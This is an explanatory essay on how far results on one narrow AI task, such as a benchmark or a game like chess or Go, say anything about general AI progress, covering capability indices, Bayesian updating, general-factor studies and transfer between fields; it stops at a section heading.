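# What progress on one narrow task says about AI progress overall

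## What it means to infer general progress from one task

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) covers thousands of tasks, from translating contracts to proving theorems, and nobody can follow them all. Most people therefore judge it by one task they know well, such as an examination in their field, a famous open problem, the product their company sells, or the code they write with an AI assistant. A mathematician may conclude that AI in general is advancing quickly when a new model solves the problem they were working on. An accountant who sees the same model garble a tax return may conclude that progress has stalled, and so may a firm whose AI security scanner does not find more flaws with this year's model than with last year's.

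Each of them has real evidence about one task. How much that evidence shows about AI as a whole depends partly on what "as a whole" means and partly on how often the same result would have appeared without general progress.

### Terms

An indicator is a single task or score that people use to judge progress on something broader, usually general capability, which is whatever makes a model do well across many different tasks. The most common kind of indicator is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share it solves.

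A benchmark becomes saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. If scores level off just below 100%, the plateau may reflect only the test's maximum score.

A score also depends on the scaffold and on how much effort went into elicitation. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of finding prompts and scaffolds that bring out what a model can do. The same model may fail a task as a plain chatbot and complete it once an engineer lets it run its own code, read the error messages and try again, so a report that "the AI failed" is not a result about the model alone.

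### Four meanings of overall progress

People who argue about the pace of AI often mean different things by progress. Some mean higher average scores. Epoch AI, a research group, uses scores on dozens of benchmarks to estimate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability. Such a scale is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own domain, so a breakthrough in one field may not change the index at all.

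Others take general progress to mean that AI can do a wider range of tasks. Allen Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field advances by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements, so one could write its history as a "geography of tasks". A model can raise its average score by improving at tasks it can already partly do, without becoming able to do any new ones.

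Progress can also mean more economic usefulness, which may lag far behind test scores or run ahead of them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives an example of each. An autopilot that issues the correct control inputs 99% of the time is about as useless as a much worse one, because only the last fraction of a percent makes it safe. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even with a very low success rate.

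Finally, some people care most about faster AI research, because it would make later advances come sooner. Progress in writing code for experiments could matter a lot to them even if it helped nobody outside the laboratories.

None of the four has a natural unit. To call progress "fast", or a new model "a big leap", one needs a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. Epoch's own formula helps to explain why. It treats the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

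score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Set α_b to 1. A model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty then scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%. But the factor of two comes from the choice of curve. On a straight line the second step would be about 1.7 times the first, and according to Lewis a straight line, clipped at the ends, fits the benchmark data about as well.

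The numbers on Epoch's scale are also conventions. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while an earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7. Epoch agrees that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, but says the scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point difference is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Lewis disputes this because he thinks the data establish the order of the models but very little about the distances between them.

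METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Lizka Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, counts this among the more natural measures, but Lewis points out an awkward consequence of treating minutes as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so a single version change would have added more capability than the entire previous history of AI.

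Counting tasks is itself difficult because someone has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose a model solves 60 more FrontierMath problems, raising its score by 20 points. As Vaintrob notes, the same increase could occur because the model became much better at mathematics or because it acquired one missing skill that 60 similar problems required.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary because money is a genuine unit. But the price customers will pay for an upgrade measures how much they value it, which depends on rival products and work habits as well as on the model. Research speed means progress per year, so measuring it requires a unit of progress first. Efficiency does not supply one. A new method that matches an older model with a tenth of the computing power is ten times as efficient, but using it with the full amount of computing power would not necessarily produce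 a model ten times as capable.

A benchmark can still support the claim that one model is better than another at coding, or that a model can now do something no model could do before. The practical remedy for claims about pace is to replace "AI progress is fast" with a statement that someone could later check, such as "the average score on these fifty benchmarks will rise more next year than it did last year".

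### How much one result should change an estimate

Once the claim is definite, probability theory gives a rule for how far one result should move a person's confidence in it. The result counts by how much likelier it is if general progress is fast than if it is not. How impressive it looks does not enter separately. In symbols, with *E* for the result,

P(fast | *E*) = P(*E* | fast) P(fast) / [P(*E* | fast) P(fast) + P(*E* | not fast) P(not fast)]

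Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI progress is fast. A model then passes a test that its developer spent a long time preparing it for. She thinks the model had an 80% chance of passing if general progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is not, because the preparation would probably have worked in either case. Her new estimate of the chance that general progress is fast is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 57%.

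Now suppose that a model solves a problem that nobody prepared it for and that every earlier system had failed to solve. She would again have given this result a probability of 0.8 under fast progress, but only 0.1 without it. The estimate rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. Since the two results were equally likely under fast progress, the difference between 57% and 89% comes entirely from how likely each was without it.

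The same rule applies to failures. If the model had failed the test it was ready for, that failure would have had a probability of 0.2 under fast progress and 0.4 otherwise, and her estimate would have dropped to 33%. That is a change of 17 points, compared with 7 for the success, because she already expected the model to succeed. Failure on the long-unsolved problem would have lowered her estimate to 18%. Many everyday failures are far weaker evidence than either of these. If an assistant fails at a job because it cannot open the company's files, that failure might have a probability of 0.7 under fast progress and 0.8 otherwise, which would lower a 50% estimate to 47%.

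By the same rule, if success on a task would not change someone's estimate of general progress, failure cannot change it either. People often break this rule, for example when a sceptic dismisses a benchmark if models pass it but cites it if they fail, or when an enthusiast does the reverse.

Benchmarks are rarely independent, so seeing the same trend on many of them adds less evidence than it seems to. Twenty independent results, each as weak as the 0.8-against-0.6 case, would raise a 50% estimate to 99.7%. But Vaintrob suggests that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to about three separate observations, which would raise it only to 70%.

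The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are guesses, and people tend to guess badly because they judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for humans. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists this among the field's persistent fallacies. Machines have often mastered things people find hard, such as chess, more easily than things people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement. This mistake recurs through much of the history of game-playing programs.

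### Chess, Go and the "first step"

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that because most people believe chess requires thinking, a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, went further in 1958, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

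In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared claims about chess programs with the recorded games. The program of Newell, Shaw and Simon played poor but legal chess, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus saw the same pattern in machine translation, where early researchers solved many problems quickly and took this as a sign that a working system was near. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had pointed out that these were the easiest problems. When two researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", Dreyfus answered that on this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for the error, the "first-step fallacy". To infer from an early success that further work of the same kind will reach the goal, one must already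 assume that such work leads there.

Dreyfus also reasoned from failure, less successfully. He argued that human players first sense which part of the board matters and only then calculate, whereas programs can only count out moves, and the number of moves to count grows exponentially. He took the stagnation of chess programs as a sign of this general limit. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) ridiculed him for the related suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

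In May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won mainly by searching through possible moves. John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that beating a champion this way required examining 200 million positions per second. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human considers fewer than 100 per move. Computers' earlier weak play had been poor evidence that they would stay worse than people. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that only a year earlier he had told his students that people would remain better at chess for many more years.

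Strong chess play turned out to be poor evidence of general intelligence. In 1990, Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, whose work led to Deep Blue, restated Shannon's dilemma in Scientific American, writing that a successful machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. After the match, many commentators quickly drew the second conclusion.

The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds fast. McCarthy (1997), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *AI as Sport*, a review from a month after the match, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Early programs had imitated some of the ways people think about chess. They discarded unpromising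 moves early, and one Soviet program recognised a bad move by analogy with a similar position. Programmers dropped both methods because raw computation won more games. No program could split a position into parts, study each part and then consider how they interact, as people do. McCarthy guessed that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before and the programs would play badly. Ensmenger likewise concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory despite its success.

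McCarthy expected Go to expose the gap, because a position can allow up to 361 moves and he thought a program would have to divide the board into parts. As late as 2007 he called Go programs "very bad players". In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from play against itself, and nobody had programmed it to divide the board. Its method was also an advance, since the same kind of learning could work in other games. But AlphaGo played only Go. Its makers described the game as among the most challenging of domains, and Mitchell asked in response for whom it was challenging. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had named charades as a game far harder for a machine.

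Mitchell's 2021 paper gave the old objection its current form. The first fallacy she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which had been hailed as a step toward general AI. She added that benchmark names encourage the error. After models beat human scores on a "Reading Comprehension" dataset, journalists reported that computers read better than people, although the test covered a very limited form of reading and models could often pass it through statistical shortcuts.

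### Specialised systems and general models

Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 could do many tasks it was not specifically built for. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to play chess, and it could do nothing else. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, but it could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Its successors write working software and hold long conversations, although Mitchell had counted conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that were proving much harder than people expected. Her warning against treating one success as a step toward others fits specialised systems well, but the claim she warned against has held up better for general models.

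The likelihood rule explains why the difference matters. McCarthy described Deep Blue's victory as the end of a 22-year engineering effort. With that much work on one game, and with computers getting faster every year, a win was likely whether or not AI was advancing in general, so the likelihoods are close to the case of 0.8 against 0.6. When a general model does the same task without special preparation, the success is harder to explain unless the model has also improved at other things, so the likelihoods move toward 0.8 against 0.1. The rule also applies to failures. Deep Blue's inability to summarise a newspaper article was certain under any hypothesis about AI, so it was not evidence for any of them. If a general model failed to do so after competent elicitation, that would be evidence of a weakness.

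Most current examples fall between these two. A developer may train a general model intensively on competition mathematics, then add a scaffold that checks each answer and tries again. A model that wins a medal this way can also draft a letter or explain a statute, but its mathematical result may depend as much on targeted effort as Deep Blue's chess did.

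## The view that one task reflects a general ability

A model's result on one test can be a useful guide to its other abilities, even when the developer trained it hard for that test. Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in coding and science too, so many people who follow AI treat any single score as an imperfect measure of general capability. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on this idea and compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability rather than particular skills.

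On this view, a mathematician who sees a new model solve a hard math problem also learns something about how well it would draft a contract, even if nobody has tested it on contracts. How much she learns depends on how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate, and why.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree by comparing how they rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and a correlation of about 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15, according to Epoch's note on its method), the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores in each field depended mainly on skills specific to that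 field, the gap should be much wider.

If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have an ordinary correlation of *r*, the best guess for a model's score on one test is *r* times its score on the other, with both scores measured in standard deviations above the average model. Actual scores scatter around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). With *r* = 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics is expected to be 0.73 standard deviations above average in coding, and it has about an 86% chance of being better than average at coding. The standard deviation around that guess is 0.68, compared with 1 without the mathematics score, so knowing the mathematics score removes about a third of the uncertainty.

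Correlations compare two benchmarks at a time. Principal component analysis covers all of them at once. It finds the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that captures the most variation between models, then the best remaining sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no component would stand out. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of all the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The weights were fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.25 for the main part of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (coding). Only one other component, which separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, came close to standing out from chance. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using the most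 similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they are.

An earlier study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found the same pattern in a much larger group of models, using methods from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor. For AI models, the general factor is the one statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in their benchmark scores.

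Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They compared these on 12 tests of common sense, reading, mathematics and subject knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. A set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated most strongly with this factor, at 0.96. In this sample, a model's score on those questions alone would have given a very good idea of its general standing.

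The tests were less varied than their names suggest. Nine of the 12 came from one multiple-choice examination, MMLU, and none required a model to use tools or finish a long task. This similarity probably raised the correlations, while short tests lowered some of them. The weakest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same examination, which had only 51 and 41 questions. A low correlation may therefore reflect noisy measurement rather than different abilities.

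### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number per model can summarise those differences. Averaging each model's scores will not produce that number, because few models have scores on the same benchmarks. A new benchmark may be so hard that every older model would score zero, and it may be saturated before later models appear.

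*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. It uses the logistic formula given earlier, in which the predicted score depends only on the slope α_b and the difference between the model's capability C_m and the benchmark's difficulty D_b. If all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a small range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope.

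This connects models that share no benchmark. In an invented example, an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 1, and the old one's difficulty is set at 0.

1. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark. A score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, so A's capability is 0.
2. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts its capability at 2.
3. Model B scores 27% on the new benchmark. That score means that B is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3.
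4. Model C has a score only on the new benchmark, 73%. That puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4.

Model C is therefore four units more capable than model A, although nobody has given them the same test. Model B provides the link.

Real scores never fit together so exactly. After leaving out models with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

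Many sets of numbers would fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. To settle on one set, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales these numbers for the published index and repeats the calculation as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

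The formula doesn't use release dates or information about computing power. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 of the original units per year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A single number leaves out some of the variation in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues compared the scores that their formula predicts with the real ones. The predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The remaining errors were partly systematic, since Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The ECI also correlates strongly with most individual benchmarks (median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96), but Epoch AI points out that those benchmarks are themselves inputs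 to the index.

Predicting METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a more demanding test. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models for which they had both figures, then predicted the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation among the remaining models. When they used scores on individual benchmarks instead of estimated capability, the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% of the variation and FrontierMath for 97%, although the FrontierMath figure is based on only about ten models. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were worse than giving every model the average time horizon.

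These results support the idea of a general capability, because a score combining one set of tests predicted performance on another. They also show the risk of relying on one test, since most single benchmarks predicted less well than the combined score. But time horizons and benchmark scores both rise from year to year, so the prediction may have worked partly because newer models are better at both.

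### The effect of release dates

Every correlation reported so far has the same problem. Among pupils aged 6 to 16, reading ability and running speed correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Within a single class, most of that correlation disappears. Collections of AI models resemble the mixed-age group. Epoch AI notes that its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

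A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models with the same release date. If *x* and *y* are the tests and *t* is the date,

r_xy·t = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)]

Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.73 and that each correlates at 0.71 with release date. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for release date, is (0.73 − 0.71²) / (1 − 0.71²), or about 0.46. A model that scores one standard deviation above the average for its release date on one test would be expected to score only 0.46 standard deviations above that average on the other, with a residual spread of 0.89. Knowing its score on one test would then reduce the uncertainty about the other by only about a tenth, compared with about a third when release date is ignored.

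Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much release dates matter among recent models. Zhu used a copy, saved on 6 July 2026, of the public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on many companies' models. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks with enough scores. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as low or high reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

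The models ranked similarly across the benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then applied factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of this shared variation, and a comparison with random data supported keeping only that factor. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores on it (R² = 0.505). This corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, the value in the illustration above.

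To remove the trend, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then repeated the factor analysis on each configuration's distance from the line. The leading factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. Before collecting the data, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, so the result narrowly missed the prediction. More importantly, the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data from the 96 configurations are not enough to establish that removing the trend weakens the factor at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, leaving 89, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. In both versions, one factor still accounted for most of the common variance after the adjustment.

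Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional assignments and multi-step banking tasks. A simple average of the other scores, mostly from academic and coding tests, accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, while release date and model size accounted for only 46%. The average still included the other economic benchmarks, so this was not a completely clean test of whether academic and coding scores predict performance on work-like tasks.

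Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. It appeared under two linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. Under two methods built from decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted the economic scores more accurately. Under those methods, the three factors also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information suggests that models differ in several smaller ways that one number misses, not that there is a separate ability for economic work.

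In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the date trend from a much smaller dataset of 19 models and five benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, but their mean fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Krakauer also examined models released close together, for which dates should hardly matter. The component's share was 92% among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to laboratories beginning to specialise. With only seven models in each group, the difference may be due to chance, and Krakauer describes the statistical conclusions as provisional.

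Larger models tend to score better on most tests, which creates a similar difficulty. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, where "construct validity" means how well a test measures the ability its users believe it measures. The study covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. Kearns concluded that the general ability in Ilić and Gignac's study is best explained as a stand-in for size.

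Kearns proposed a model in which size influences several distinct abilities, rather than a single general factor, and those abilities produce the scores. It gave two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%. Before fitting the model, he converted the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. The converted scores gave almost the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, when he left size out. The number of large factors therefore depended on how he treated the scores, not on including size, so the split is weaker evidence against a general ability than it appears. His model also predicted hidden tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

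General capability could still be real even if it is linked to model size or release date. Larger models may do better at many tasks because size improves something that all those tasks require. Zhu similarly argues that newer models have better training data and methods, so removing the date trend also removes real improvement.

Which correlation to use therefore depends on the question. A company choosing between two models released in the same month should use the correlation adjusted for the trend over time. Someone asking whether AI has improved since 2023 should use the unadjusted one, because the trend is what they are asking about. But a shared trend is not evidence of a general ability, since mathematics and coding scores would rise together over the years even if developers had to improve each one separately.

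### What a general factor does and does not mean

Krakauer distinguishes two things that people call general intelligence. One is the statistical regularity that scores on different tests go up and down together. The other is a single capacity inside the person or machine that causes those scores. Evidence for the regularity is not automatically evidence for the capacity. A consumer price index usefully summarises thousands of prices without making any of them rise. Likewise, a general factor might summarise the effects of shared training data, a common method or broad investment by developers, whether or not a single ability also exists.

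Ilić and Gignac were cautious for a related reason. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (skills and knowledge that the models acquired in training). The difference could matter a great deal when predicting performance on a task unlike anything in the training data, though it matters little for another examination of a familiar kind.

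A general factor also describes how models differ, not how capable they are. If every model gained ten points on every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation would stay the same. Psychologists have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, as Ilić and Gignac note, so a strong factor among AI models does not show that they are close to human ability. The fall from 92% to 77% in Krakauer's figures, if real, would mean that models had become less alike in their strengths. That can happen while all of them improve, so the fall would not show that progress had slowed.

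The factor is general only across the tests that researchers have chosen to run. A benchmark of a job that every current model fails would contribute nothing to it, because the models' scores would not differ. The ECI has the same limitation. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. The index's weights are also partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

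### What one score can predict

A single score is most reliable for ranking models released far apart. Continuing the illustration above, suppose that release dates have a standard deviation of six months and that each test correlates at 0.71 with the date. A model will then beat one released a year earlier on any given test about 92% of the time. We can make that prediction from the dates alone, so a mathematics result confirming that a 2026 model is better than a 2024 model adds little to what we could already infer about which is better at coding.

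Ranking models of the same age is harder. When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.73, the model that does better on one test, out of two chosen at random, also does better on the other about 76% of the time. Adjusting for date lowers the correlation to 0.46 and this figure to 65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The leading models are also close together. When Ho and colleagues published their estimates, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four or five months of progress at the usual rate. A buyer who uses mathematics scores to choose among them for legal work could easily pick the wrong one.

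The simplest forecast for the next release is that the existing trend will continue. Ho and colleagues checked how well this forecast would have worked in September 2024. A straight line through the best models up to then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast would still have been close, despite coming just before this major change in method. But it used the combined scale, and a single benchmark gives a much shorter usable trend because models soon score near its maximum.

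It is often more interesting to ask whether a new model shows that progress has sped up, which depends on how far its score is above the trend. With the adjusted correlation of 0.46, a model one standard deviation above the trend in mathematics has about a 70% chance of being above the trend in coding. Such a result is evidence of a broader advance, but a model above the trend in mathematics alone would not be unusual.

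Even a broad index gives many false alarms when used to detect changes in the pace of AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated progress at known rates. When they doubled the rate for all models, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the rate stayed the same, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. On real data, it placed a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of their threshold of two. They recommend combining such a signal with other evidence, which is even more important when the signal is a jump on one benchmark.

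A high score is also weaker evidence about a closely related skill than one might expect. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 openly available models four well-known tests of common sense. They then tested whether the scores helped predict performance on eight other tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what another person falsely believes. To separate common sense from general capability, they controlled for each model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They also made their predictions for model families that they had left out of the fitting.

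The common-sense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks. They helped most with false beliefs and with judging whether a sequence of physical events was plausible, and hardly at all with sarcasm. Gevers and Daelemans also found little sign that tests of social common sense were especially good at predicting social tasks, or tests of physical common sense at predicting physical ones. Some of their task sets were small, one with only 31 examples, so the study may have missed weak relationships. But if much of a narrow score reflects a model's general level, adding a test from a different field will usually improve the estimate of that level more than adding another of the same kind.

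## The view that each field improves only when developers work on it

Scores in mathematics, coding and science could rise together even if getting better at one didn't help with the others. A company that sells one model to many kinds of customer has reason to improve it in many fields at once, and each new release would then score higher in almost every field. On this view, if a model suddenly becomes good at mathematics, that is mainly evidence that its developer worked on mathematics.

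The dispute is about transfer, which occurs when training a model on some tasks improves its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. The stronger the transfer, the more evidence a breakthrough in one field provides about progress in others. If transfer is weak, seeing a model solve a mathematician's problem reveals little about how well it drafts contracts.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

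Greg Burnham of Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

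Burnham sees precedents for both narrow and general progress. AlphaGo's skill at Go was useless for anything else. But as early language models grew, training them only to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text made them better than specialised programs at one language task after another.

Tables of benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, and a little algebra shows why. Let *x*_i be a model's score in field *i*, measured from the average model. In the deep world,

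*x*_i = λ_i *g* + ε_i

where *g* is the underlying ability, λ_i is how much field *i* depends on it, and ε_i is everything else. The contingent world has no *g*. But if developers divide their total effort *T* among the fields in roughly fixed proportions, then

*x*_i = λ_i *T* + ε_i

where λ_i now reflects the share of effort that the field gets and how well that effort pays off. The equations have the same form, so they predict the same correlations, and factor analysis would find one large factor in either world. The scores alone cannot reveal whether that factor is an ability or a budget.

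In a purely deep world, a developer's extra effort on one field raises *g*, so every other field improves too. In a purely contingent world, only the chosen field improves. If a model's mathematics scores are a year ahead of the trend, then, apart from noise, its coding should also be about a year ahead under the deep explanation and on trend under the contingent one. Someone who considers the two explanations equally likely would expect coding to be about six months ahead.

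The contingent and deep worlds would also differ if money ran short. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally in a contingent world, but only while growth and investment let developers pay for every gain on every benchmark. In a deep world, a company that cut back to two or three fields would still see its models improve in the others.

In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), Burnham still treats the question as open. One deep explanation he mentions is that models can reason coherently over increasingly long stretches of text, which would help with almost any difficult task.

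### Claude's uneven strengths

Companies do not all concentrate on the same fields, so differences between their models offer some evidence. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, the largest component after the general one separates Claude models from the rest. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model carries out a long series of actions, such as The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. It gives negative weights to VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

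Burnham thinks this pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities. The company concentrated on coding agents, and without a separate effort its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers this only weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since the component was barely distinguishable from noise. At most, it shows that a developer can improve some skills more than others, which rules out the purely deep world but is still compatible with a lot of transfer.

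Epoch AI later measured these differences directly with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

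Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied these indices in May. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general ECI, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap was smaller in recent models, and was within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently improved by 14 points per year, so one point is about a month of progress.

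The old weakness on FrontierMath soon disappeared. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier, while GPT-5.5 solved about 75% and Claude Opus 4.5, which had been current at the start of the year, solved less than 10%.

Either explanation fits this reversal. Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, or its models may have improved at mathematics as part of a general improvement. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic does not publish its spending by field. Future scores on the benchmark will not help much, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model on the same tier, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show.

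The field indices also cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than other fields over the years, because Epoch scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show a sudden jump, or a company moving from below its general level to above it.

### Learning from automatically checkable tasks

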